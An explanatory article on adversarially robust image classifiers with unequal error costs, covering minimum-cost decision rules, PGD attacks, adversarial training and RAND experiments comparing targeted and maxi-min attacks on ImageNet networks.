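# Adversarially robust classifiers with unequal error costs: methods, attacks and trade-offs

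## What are error costs, adversarial attacks and robust classifiers?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Developers usually rate them by accuracy, the share of inputs they label correctly. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but the people affected often consider some errors worse than others. For example, a classifier that labels tumour images as malignant or benign can raise a false alarm, which sends a patient with a harmless growth for further tests, or it can miss a cancer. Most people would accept several false alarms to avoid one missed cancer.

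Two lines of research are relevant to such a program. Cost-sensitive classification concerns errors of unequal cost, and adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the classifier err.

### From scores to decisions

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

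$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ for the input $x$. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a tumour image a logit of 2 for benign and 0 for malignant. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the probability of benign is 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and the probability of malignant is about 0.12. These probabilities are estimates, and how well they match observed frequencies (their calibration) varies between networks.

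The usual way to decide is the most-probable-class rule, which here gives "benign". Whether that is a sensible decision depends on what the errors cost. A cost matrix lists those costs, with $C(y \to k)$ for the cost of deciding class $k$ when the true class is $y$. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost 10:

| True class | Decide benign | Decide malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 1 (false alarm) |
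| Malignant | 10 (miss) | 0 |

The expected cost of a decision is the average of its possible costs, weighted by the probability of each true class:

$$\text{cost}(k \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, C(y \to k)$$

The minimum-cost rule picks the decision that makes this sum smallest. For the image above, the expected cost is 0.12 × 10, or about 1.2, for "benign" and 0.88 × 1, or about 0.88, for "malignant". The rule therefore picks "malignant", although the network assigns "benign" about seven times the probability. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard account of this rule, using the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

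With two classes the rule reduces to a threshold. Write $p$ for the probability of malignant, $c_f$ for the cost of a false alarm and $c_m$ for the cost of a miss. Deciding "malignant" costs $(1-p)\,c_f$ on average, and deciding "benign" costs $p\,c_m$. "Malignant" is the cheaper decision when

$$(1-p)\,c_f < p\,c_m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10, the threshold is 1/11, about 9%. With equal costs it is 50%. Only the ratio matters, so costs of 100 and 1,000 lead to the same decisions as 1 and 10. Choosing the ratio is hard. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, a RAND Corporation study, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) ask whether missing a malignant tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, and leave the answer to be decided for each application. The corresponding thresholds are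 about 9%, 1% and 0.1%.

Elkan also warned against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. A well-known German loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, even though the bank has the same cash after either refusal. This inconsistency distorts comparisons of total cost.

Changing the training data can, in theory, have the same effect as moving the threshold. A learning algorithm that aims for accuracy in effect uses a threshold of 1/2, and Elkan proved that multiplying the number of benign training examples by $c_f/c_m$, here one tenth, changes the threshold to 1/11. He still recommended training on the original data and applying the costs afterwards to the predicted probabilities, because rebalancing had little effect on the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees he examined. His advice may therefore not apply to neural networks. *Instance-Level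 Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) still presents the two results as the theoretical foundation of the field.

### Inputs altered on purpose

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that the eye can hardly detect. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

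Random noise harms a classifier far less than changes designed to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could barely read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. Changes designed to fool the network, about one sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so an attacker does not always need access to the target network.

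Tumour classifiers have the same weakness. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* describes a network whose accuracy at telling benign from malignant breast tumours fell from 98.90% to 10.99% when the images were attacked. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a single faint noise pattern against one pathology model and added it unchanged to other images. It lowered the accuracy of seven pathology models by between 16.1 and 51.6 percentage points on a collection of tumour images that had not been used to design it.

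That pattern distorts how the models represent the tissue without pushing them towards any particular wrong answer, but an attacker can also aim for a specific error. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) uses the term "directional" for attacks that push the prediction towards a chosen wrong class. Its leading example is a malignant scan that the model classifies as benign, which is the more worrying error when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

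### The perturbation budget

A claim of robustness means little without a limit on what the attacker may do. An attacker with no limit could simply replace the picture. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε, and measure the change δ with a norm, a mathematical measure of size. The two common choices are:

- The ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8.
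- The ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The attacker can spread this budget thinly or spend it on a few pixels.

Attack budgets are not comparable across norms. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, and shifting each by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget for such images is 0.5, which is a much weaker threat overall but would let the attacker move a single value by half its range.

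Neither norm matches what people mean by "looks the same". In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) use the ℓ∞ norm because visual similarity is hard to define rigorously, and they point out that small geometric transformations can also fool classifiers. A network that resists every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 may still misclassify a slightly rotated scan.

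### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to look for adversarial examples within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is large when the true class $y$ gets a low probability. PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss larger. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

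1. Add a random change within the budget to the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
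5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $L$ for the loss, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) explains that PGD's many small steps and random start make it much better at finding errors, especially in networks trained to resist attack. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, and researchers call an attack with access to them white-box. A black-box attacker lacks this access and may, for example, build the altered image on a substitute network, hoping that it also fools the target network.

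For a malignant tumour, each step lowers $p$, and the attack succeeds when $p$ falls below the threshold in use. If a malignant image has $p = 0.9$, the attacker must shift the difference between the two logits by 2.2 to cause a miss under the 50% threshold, but by 4.5 under the 1/11 threshold. For a benign image with $p = 0.05$, the shift needed to cause a false alarm falls from 2.9 to 0.6. The minimum-cost rule therefore makes misses harder to provoke and false alarms easier, but it doesn't make the logits harder to move.

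### Adversarial training

To make the logits harder to move, one has to change the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change δ within the budget that increases the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses the weights θ to keep this worst-case loss low on average. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels.

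Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, but Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close enough. When they started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Training against PGD also requires a large network, because small ones assigned every image to the same class.

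"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The second figure is the network's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget.

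That result dates from 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models, lists a best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 75.28% at the same budget, with 93.6% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a much harder set with a thousand classes, the best model reaches 62.12% at half that budget and 78.80% on unaltered images. Even the best of these models are less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary networks.

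Adversarial training also works on medical images. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* reports that adversarially trained networks outperformed ordinary ones under attack by more than 60 percentage points on chest X-rays, 73 on skin images and 46 on eye scans, again with some loss on unaltered images.

### Surviving a test and holding a certificate

Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used in the test. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD scored 50.0% against 7 steps. A stronger attack might lower the figure further, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Zhang and Evans note that new attacks have repeatedly broken defences that had withstood earlier ones.

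Testers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that leaves defenders little room to choose a weak one, and Bunzel's figures are based on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes its four parts: two improved versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. Using the same set makes results comparable, but it cannot show that no successful attack exists.

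A certificate is a proof, for one given input, that no change within the budget causes a specified error. Under the most-probable-class rule, no attack within the budget can cause a malignant image to be missed if the minimum of the malignant logit minus the benign logit, over all allowed changes, is above zero. Computing this minimum exactly is intractable for all but small networks, so the method that Zhang and Evans build on computes a lower bound by searching a larger but simpler set of outputs that contains all the real ones. A positive bound proves that no such attack exists, but a negative bound is inconclusive, since the image may be safe and the bound too loose to show it.

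So the share of images with a certificate understates the true robustness, while the share that survive an attack overstates it. The gap between the two can be wide. Certificates also required a lot of computation. In the worst case, the computation needed for the basic method grows with the square of the network's size, which in 2018 limited it to small networks.

### Where error costs drop out

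None of these measures of robustness includes the costs of different errors. The cross-entropy loss in the min-max problem penalises a malignant image at $p = 0.1$ as much as a benign one at $p = 0.9$, and robust accuracy counts each as one error. Suppose two classifiers each get 750 of 1,000 attacked tumour images right, a robust accuracy of 75%. The first makes 200 false alarms and 50 misses, and the second makes 50 false alarms and 200 misses. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10, the total cost is 700 for the first classifier and 2,050 for the second.

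Cost-sensitive learning accounts for unequal costs but not for attackers. The threshold of 1/11 is only as reliable as the probability it is applied to, which an attacker tries to falsify. Zhang and Evans found only a few earlier methods that handled both unequal costs and an attacker, such as a 2004 spam filter. All of them were for simple classifiers and did not extend directly to neural networks. Zhang and Evans also tested ordinary cost-sensitive networks under attack, and these failed much as standard networks do. They therefore built the cost matrix into robust training. Hartnett and colleagues instead took networks that were already robust and applied the minimum-cost rule to the output.

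## How can a robust classifier be made cost-sensitive without retraining?

The minimum-cost rule needs only class probabilities from a trained network, so developers can add it to a finished robust network as a last step, with any number of classes and without changing the weights.

Because the costs are applied after the model estimates probabilities, they can differ from one input to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses 20 by refusing a legitimate one, because the refusal annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Using the same fraud model for every payment, the bank should refuse a 100-dollar payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a 1,000-dollar payment when it exceeds about 4%.

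The two-class version is now a standard feature of machine-learning software. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the popular Python library scikit-learn, demonstrates it on the German loan dataset whose cost matrix Elkan criticised.

### Decisions as regions of a triangle

With three classes, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one class, and at the centre each class has probability one third. A decision rule divides the triangle into regions, one per decision. Choosing the most probable class gives three equal regions that meet at the centre.

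Hartnett and colleagues give an example in which class 3 is sensitive. Confusing classes 1 and 2 costs 1, a false alarm costs 3 and a miss costs 10. The expected costs of the three decisions are

$$\text{cost}(1) = p_2 + 10p_3, \qquad \text{cost}(2) = p_1 + 10p_3, \qquad \text{cost}(3) = 3p_1 + 3p_2$$

If the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for classes 1, 2 and 3, the expected costs of choosing those classes are 2.75, 3 and 2.25. The rule therefore picks class 3, although class 1 is twice as probable.

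The borders lie where two decisions have the same expected cost. Classes 1 and 2 tie when $p_1 = p_2$, as they do under the most-probable-class rule. For all three to tie, $p_1$ and $p_2$ must share a value $p$ with $p + 10p_3 = 6p$, so $p_3$ is half of $p$. The borders therefore meet at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where every decision has an expected cost of 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. This is the rule's highest expected cost in the example, because at every other point at least one decision has a lower expected cost. Compared with the most-probable-class rule, the meeting point is farther from the corner of class 3, and the region for class 3 grows from a third of the triangle to 8/13, about 62%.

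The borders are straight because each expected cost is a weighted sum of the probabilities. *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge* (2025) adds the option of passing the image to a larger model for a fee whenever the lowest expected cost exceeds that fee. In the example, a fee of 2 would create a fourth region around the meeting point. The paper also notes that the borders can be calculated in advance only for a calibrated model. If a network overstates its confidence, the borders are still straight but in the wrong places.

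A decision region can also disappear. Elkan points out that the rule never needs a decision if another costs no more, whatever the true class is. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) used this in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* to stop a network that labels every pixel of a street scene from predicting "sky". They gave that prediction a cost of 1,000 regardless of the true class.

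### A thousand classes

Hartnett and colleagues ran their main experiment on ImageNet with three adversarially trained networks that Xie and colleagues released in 2018: ResNet-152 Baseline, ResNet-152 Denoise and ResNeXt-101. The last two also contain layers that filter noise out of their internal features.

ImageNet has no malignant classes, so Hartnett and colleagues declared 100 of its 1,000 classes sensitive and the other 900 insensitive. They shuffled the labels first, to avoid grouping similar classes together. A correct decision costs nothing, and the errors cost:

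| True class | Decide a wrong insensitive class | Decide a wrong sensitive class |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitive | 1 | 5 (false alarm) |
| Sensitive | 200 (miss) | 2 |

They call these values "mostly chosen arbitrarily", but they avoided two extremes. If a miss cost far more than any other error, the rule would always predict a sensitive class, and if all errors cost nearly the same, it would mostly pick the most probable class.

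The point at which the decision turns sensitive follows from the table. Let $S$ be the total probability of the 100 sensitive classes, $p_a$ the probability of the likeliest insensitive class and $p_s$ that of the likeliest sensitive class. The best insensitive decision costs $(1 - S - p_a) + 200S$, and the best sensitive decision costs $5(1-S) + 2(S - p_s)$. The sensitive decision is cheaper when

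$$S > \frac{4 + p_a - 2p_s}{202}$$

The threshold is between 2.4% and 2.5% if one insensitive class holds nearly all the probability. It falls to just under 2% if the insensitive probability is spread thinly over hundreds of classes and the sensitive probability is all in one class.

Suppose a network gives 97% to one harmless class and spreads the remaining 3% evenly over the sensitive ones. Predicting the harmless class has an expected cost of 6, because the cost of a miss is so high, while predicting a sensitive class has an expected cost of about 4.9. The rule therefore picks a sensitive class, although that class has a probability of only 0.03%. For an uninformative network that gives every class the same probability, $S$ would be 10% and the rule would also pick a sensitive class.

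### How far an attacker has to push

In the tumour example, with a cost ratio of 10, the minimum-cost rule increased the change in logit difference an attacker needs to cause a miss by 2.3 and reduced the change needed to cause a false alarm by the same amount. The ImageNet ratio of 40 has a larger effect. With two classes, the log-odds of the sensitive class, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the difference between the two logits, where $p$ is the probability of that class. If a false alarm costs 5 and a miss costs 200, the minimum-cost rule moves the border from log-odds of 0, where the most-probable-class rule puts it, to $\ln(5/200)$, about −3.7, which corresponds to $p$ = 2.4%.

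| Image | Log-odds | Push needed under the most-probable-class rule | Push needed under the minimum-cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, $p$ = 90% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| Harmless, $p$ = 0.1% | −6.9 | 6.9 | 3.2 |

An attacker now needs more than twice the former push to cause a miss, but less than half the former push to cause a false alarm. Among images that the network classifies correctly, each sensitive image gains 3.7 units of protection and each harmless one loses 3.7, so the rule moves protection between the classes without adding any. Harmless images with $p$ between 2.4% and 50% become false alarms even without an attack.

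A hospital worried about missed cancers may accept this trade-off. It suits a security screener less well if an attacker could benefit from flooding the staff with alarms.

### Results on unaltered images

Hartnett and colleagues ran both rules on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Without any attack, the results were:

| Network | Accuracy, most probable class | Accuracy, minimum cost | Average cost, most probable class | Average cost, minimum cost |
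|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 68.3% | 61.2% | 6.47 | 2.38 |
| ResNet-152 Denoise | 65.3% | 58.5% | 7.22 | 2.68 |
| ResNet-152 Baseline | 62.3% | 55.7% | 7.73 | 2.91 |

On every network, the rule lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points and cut the average cost by more than 60%. The differences are far larger than the sampling error, which for ResNeXt-101 is about 0.3 on the first cost and 0.13 on the second.

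Hartnett and colleagues do not report how many sensitive images each rule missed, but a range can be calculated from the average costs and error rates. One image in ten is sensitive, a miss costs 200 and every other error costs between 1 and 5. With the most-probable-class rule, ResNeXt-101 had an average cost of 6.47 and an error rate of 31.7%, so it must have missed between 25% and 31% of the sensitive images. The same calculation for the minimum-cost rule gives between 2% and 10%.

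The simplest baseline for judging the cost of 2.38 is a program that ignores the image and always names the same sensitive class. Hartnett and colleagues do not report this baseline, but their costs are enough to calculate it. Nine in ten images are insensitive and cost 5 each, which adds 4.5 to the average. The remaining tenth are sensitive and cost 2 each, except for the one in a hundred that belong to the named class, so they add 0.198. The average cost is about 4.70, at an accuracy of 0.1%.

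Under this cost matrix, all three robust networks did worse with the most-probable-class rule than a program that ignores the image. For ResNeXt-101, switching to that program would cut the average cost from 6.47 to 4.70, about 43% of the whole drop to 2.38. The remaining drop, from 4.70 to 2.38, is the fairer measure of what the network contributes, a reduction of about half.

Randomly splitting ImageNet classes into sensitive and insensitive ones probably makes the most-probable-class rule look worse than it would in a clinic. ImageNet contains many groups of similar classes, such as dog breeds, which networks often confuse. After the split, about nine in ten of the classes that resemble a sensitive class are insensitive, so confusing two breeds can incur a misclassification cost of 200. Fewer confusions will be between sensitive and insensitive classes in a clinic if malignant tumours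 mostly resemble other malignant tumours, but the random split may be a fair imitation if they resemble benign ones.

### When the rule changes almost nothing

The effect is large because a miss costs 40 times as much as a false alarm. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) adds the same rule to ordinary image networks but takes the costs from a tree of categories. Mistaking a car for a bus has a low cost because the two are on nearby branches, while mistaking it for a lamppost has a higher one. Each confusion has the same cost in both directions.

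Such costs can change a decision when the network gives several classes similar probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for a rose, 0.35 for a bus and 0.25 for a car, with a cost of 1 for confusing the two vehicles and 2 for confusing either with the rose. Predicting "rose" has an expected cost of 1.2 and predicting "bus" has an expected cost of 1.05, so the rule picks "bus".

Karthik and colleagues proved that, when costs are distances in a class hierarchy, switching away from the top class cannot lower the expected cost if that class has a probability above 50%. If the top class $i$ has probability $p_i$, switching to a class $j$ at a cost distance of $h$ adds $hp_i$ to the expected cost from cases where $i$ is the true class. In all other cases together, the switch saves at most $h(1-p_i)$, because classes outside the branch that $i$ and $j$ share are equally far from both. The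 added cost is therefore greater than the saving when $p_i$ exceeds one half.

Modern networks are that confident about many images, so the rule changed few of their top predictions and made their errors only slightly less severe. It improved the ranking of the other classes much more. With the RAND costs, by contrast, the decision can change even when the network gives its top class a probability of 97%.

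### Where the numbers come from

Chan and colleagues argue that nobody can avoid choosing costs, because picking the most probable class is itself a minimum-cost rule in which every error costs the same. To show how much the choice matters, they applied three cost matrices to one trained street-scene network and measured how well it detected people on the road. With equal costs, its recall (the share of people it found) was 95.0% and its precision (the share of its "person" labels that were correct) was 89.9%. An "altruistic" matrix, which gives priority to everyone in traffic, raised recall to 99.8% and cut precision to 41.1%. An "egoistic" matrix, which counts only the safety and comfort of the car's own passengers, lowered recall to 70.1% and raised precision to 93.9%. They made up both matrices for this demonstration, and more extreme ones are possible.

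In medicine, doctors can set the decision threshold. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) asked experienced dermatologists at what probability of malignancy they would excise a lesion, and ten gave complete answers. Applying these thresholds to a trained network, without changing the network itself, raised the share of malignant lesions it would send for excision from 78.2% at the usual 50% threshold to an average of 88.9%. A second model, trained on rewards and penalties set by the same ten experts, reached 88.0%, so retraining brought no advantage in this simple choice between excising and dismissing.

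Barata and colleagues list the absence of patients' preferences as a limitation. Health researchers have measured such preferences with choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between hypothetical screening tests. For *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 250 women in England and Wales. To avoid one death from ovarian cancer, the women would accept about 205 additional false alarms or 2.6 additional misses, which implies they considered one miss as bad as about 79 false alarms.

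Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 people in the UK about an unspecified cancer. Their estimated weights imply that a miss counts about 11 times as much as a false alarm (9 to 15 times, allowing for rounding). *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports a far higher ratio for bowel cancer: its 122 participants would accept a median of 2,250 additional false alarms to find one more cancer. Patients accepted many more than professionals did.

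| Study | False alarms that weigh as much as one miss | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dennison and colleagues | about 11 | 8% |
| Hall and colleagues | about 79 | 1.2% |
| *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* | 2,250 | 0.04% |

The ratio of 40 in the ImageNet experiment lies within this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any ratio someone might propose. The ratios vary partly because the questions differed. The two surveys with the lower ratios listed deaths separately, so a miss in those surveys mainly means false reassurance and delay. In the bowel cancer study, finding one more cancer presumably included the chance of saving a life.

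A deeper problem with taking a cost ratio from such surveys is that some people's answers do not fit any ratio between misses and false alarms well. In the study by Dennison and colleagues, only about a quarter of people weighed benefits against harms. About two thirds wanted screening almost regardless of either, and the fitted model gives them a 76% to 92% probability of choosing it even when it brings only harms.

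When experts disagree about costs, one can use several cost matrices at once. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) accepts a set of candidate matrices, or a range for each cost, and guards against the worst case among them. If the experts differ only over the cost of a miss, the worst case is always the highest value proposed, so only the most cautious expert's estimate affects the result.

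### When the costs are wrong

Hartnett and colleagues doubt that people can easily turn vague, loosely shared values into a table of numbers, and they leave the effect of errors in the table to later work. With two classes, this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the rule is set for a miss that costs 200 and a false alarm that costs 5, which gives a threshold of 2.4%. If a miss really costs only 20, the rule raises needless alarms, each adding at most about 4.4 to the expected cost. If a miss really costs 2,000, the rule misses images it should have flagged, each adding up to 43.9. Underestimating the cost of a miss tenfold can therefore do ten times as much harm per image as overestimating it tenfold. Overestimates may still cost more in total, because harmless images are usually far more numerous.

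The ten dermatologists' thresholds show the same trade-off in practice. Barata and colleagues tested them on 7,375 lesions from 524 monitored patients, including 55 early melanomas. With the median threshold, 14 of the melanomas would have been removed, and 13 patients would have lost more than three benign lesions each. With the lowest of the ten thresholds, 27 melanomas would have been removed, and 98 patients would have lost more than three benign lesions each.

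Retraining did help in this case. The model trained on rewards would have removed 34 melanomas, and only 23 patients would have had more than three benign lesions removed. It used information from all of a patient's lesions, whereas a threshold applied to one lesion at a time cannot. Changing the decision rule makes better use of a network's existing probabilities but cannot add information missing from them.

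A wrong cost matrix is easier to replace if it is applied only after training. *Cost-Sensitive Classification* describes a decision-tree method that uses error costs during training, and tests it with one penalty in training and another in use. The method worked best when the two penalties matched, so anyone who revises the penalty would have to train the tree again. Karthik and colleagues also tried a category tree with its classes randomly shuffled. Their rule kept its accuracy, while networks trained with the meaningless tree made more errors. The 50% theorem explains much of that result. It shows that mild costs, whether right or wrong, cannot overturn a confident prediction, though costs with a ratio of 40 to 1 can.

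Even with the right costs, decisions go wrong if sensitive cases are rarer in use than in training. Elkan derived the correction, which for two classes adds a constant to the log-odds. If 10% of the training images were sensitive but only 1% of the images in use are, the constant is −2.4, and a probability of 5% becomes 0.5%. Without the correction, that image would exceed the 2.4% threshold and cause a false alarm.

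## What attacks does a cost-sensitive classifier face, and how well do they work?

An attacker who knows the cost matrix can aim for the errors that do the most harm. Hartnett and colleagues tested three attacks on ResNeXt-101, the most accurate of their three robust networks, and measured the average cost of the resulting errors under both decision rules. Each attack used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The attacks differ only in the quantity that PGD tries to increase:

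- **Random target.** The attacker picks a class $t$ at random and raises its log-probability, $\log p(t \mid x+\delta)$.
- **Costliest target.** The attacker raises the same quantity, but picks a class with the highest cost $C(y \to t)$. For a sensitive image this can be any of the 900 insensitive classes, and for an insensitive image any of the 100 sensitive ones.
- **Maxi-min.** The attacker raises $\min_k \text{cost}(k \mid x+\delta)$, the expected cost of the classifier's cheapest decision.

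Hartnett and colleagues introduced the maxi-min attack, which was, as far as they knew, the first to maximise cost directly. It uses only the classifier's own probabilities, not the true label.

### Why maxi-min should lose, and how it can win

If PGD could solve each of these problems exactly, maxi-min would move every image in the three-class example to the point where the three decision regions meet, because the lowest-cost decision has its highest cost there, 12/5. A targeted attack would move an image of class 3 to the corner of class 1, where the miss would cost 10. Hartnett and colleagues therefore expected maxi-min to be the weaker attack in theory.

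The expected cost of 12/5 is only the classifier's estimate. All decisions tie at the meeting point, so the actual cost for an image of class 3 is either 10 or 0, depending on how the tie is broken. With the ImageNet costs, the sensitive classes have a combined probability of about 2% at the meeting point, and every decision has an expected cost of about 4.9, whereas the actual cost of a miss is 200.

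In practice PGD rarely finds the exact solution, and maxi-min has an easier task than a targeted attack. When the network recognises a sensitive image with near certainty, moving 1% of the probability to insensitive classes raises the expected cost of the correct decision by 0.05, while moving it to other sensitive classes raises the cost by only 0.02. Maxi-min therefore pushes the image towards whichever insensitive classes are easiest to reach, whereas a targeted attack has to reach one particular class, which may look nothing like the image. The networks had also been trained to resist targeted attacks.

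For a harmless image that the network recognises, maxi-min first adds probability to the sensitive classes, but raising it beyond about 2% brings little benefit to the attack. That is rarely enough to change the most probable class. Under the most-probable-class rule, maxi-min should therefore cause fewer but higher-cost errors than a targeted attack.

### Results after ten steps

The results for ResNeXt-101 fit that expectation. The attacker had full access to the network and ran PGD for ten steps on each of the 50,000 validation images:

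| Attack | Accuracy, most probable class | Average cost, most probable class | Accuracy, minimum cost | Average cost, minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random target | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costliest target | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

Under the most-probable-class rule, maxi-min more than doubled the average cost, partly by causing costlier errors. The average cost per error (the average cost divided by the error rate) was about 20 without an attack, about 20 with the costliest targets and about 35 with maxi-min. The error rates and costs imply that the network missed 61% to 68% of the sensitive images under maxi-min, compared with 25% to 31% without an attack.

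Hartnett and colleagues were surprised that attacks aimed at the costliest targets did so little damage. This is partly because random targets were already nearly as harmful. Nine in ten classes are insensitive, so a random target for a sensitive image usually causes a miss anyway. Choosing the costliest target mainly changes the attacks on images from insensitive classes, where no error costs more than 5.

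The minimum-cost rule withstood these attacks well. Its average cost under maxi-min was 3.50, little more than half the 6.47 of the most-probable-class rule on unaltered images. It was also below the 4.70 of the classifier that always predicts the same sensitive class. For this cost matrix, using the most-probable-class rule instead of the minimum-cost rule raised the average cost more than these attacks did.

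Stronger attacks could change that comparison. An attacker who caused a miss on every sensitive image and a false alarm on every harmless one would raise the average cost to 24.5. The attacks in the table produced far lower average costs under the minimum-cost rule, either because the rule resists attack or because the attacks were too weak.

### Transfer to other networks

Hartnett and colleagues also showed the altered images to the other two robust networks, to which the attacker had no access. The average costs were:

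| Network and rule | No attack | Costliest target | Maxi-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 Denoise, most probable class | 7.22 | 8.87 | 11.68 |
| ResNet-152 Denoise, minimum cost | 2.68 | 3.07 | 3.66 |
| ResNet-152 Baseline, most probable class | 7.73 | 9.48 | 12.03 |
| ResNet-152 Baseline, minimum cost | 2.91 | 3.29 | 3.99 |

Maxi-min again raised the defender's average cost the most. Under the most-probable-class rule, it added about 4.4 for these networks, compared with 7.5 for ResNeXt-101. Under the minimum-cost rule, it added about 1 for each of the three, so the attack was almost as effective without access to the network.

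This was a fairly easy test of transfer because the three networks came from the same research group and had the same kind of training. An attacker who had to build a substitute for an unknown network might do worse.

### More steps

Ten steps is a short attack for a budget of 16/255. Hartnett and colleagues moved each pixel value by 1.6 per step on a scale from 0 to 255, so ten steps can move it by at most 16. A value that starts at one end of the allowed range can therefore get no further than the middle.

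They therefore ran all three attacks for up to 1,000 steps on 10,000 images. In many cases the attacks improved considerably up to about 100 or 200 steps. With enough steps, the costliest targets did more damage than random ones under both rules. Maxi-min remained far more effective than the others against the most-probable-class rule, but its advantage over them shrank against the minimum-cost rule. This makes sense because the theoretical argument against maxi-min assumed exact solutions, and PGD gets closer to an exact solution with more steps.

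It is hard to tell how much ground maxi-min lost in the longer runs. A single miss adds 0.02 to an average over 10,000 images, so 25 more misses raise the average cost by 0.5, about the whole gap between maxi-min and the costliest targets after ten steps. The confidence intervals in the longer runs were so wide that Hartnett and colleagues wanted larger samples, but they lacked the computing power. The ten-step result, based on 50,000 images, is more reliable. Under the minimum-cost rule, the average cost with its 95% confidence interval was 3.50 ± 0.16 for maxi-min and 2.98 ± 0.08 for the costliest targets. The difference between the costliest and random targets was well within the margin of error.

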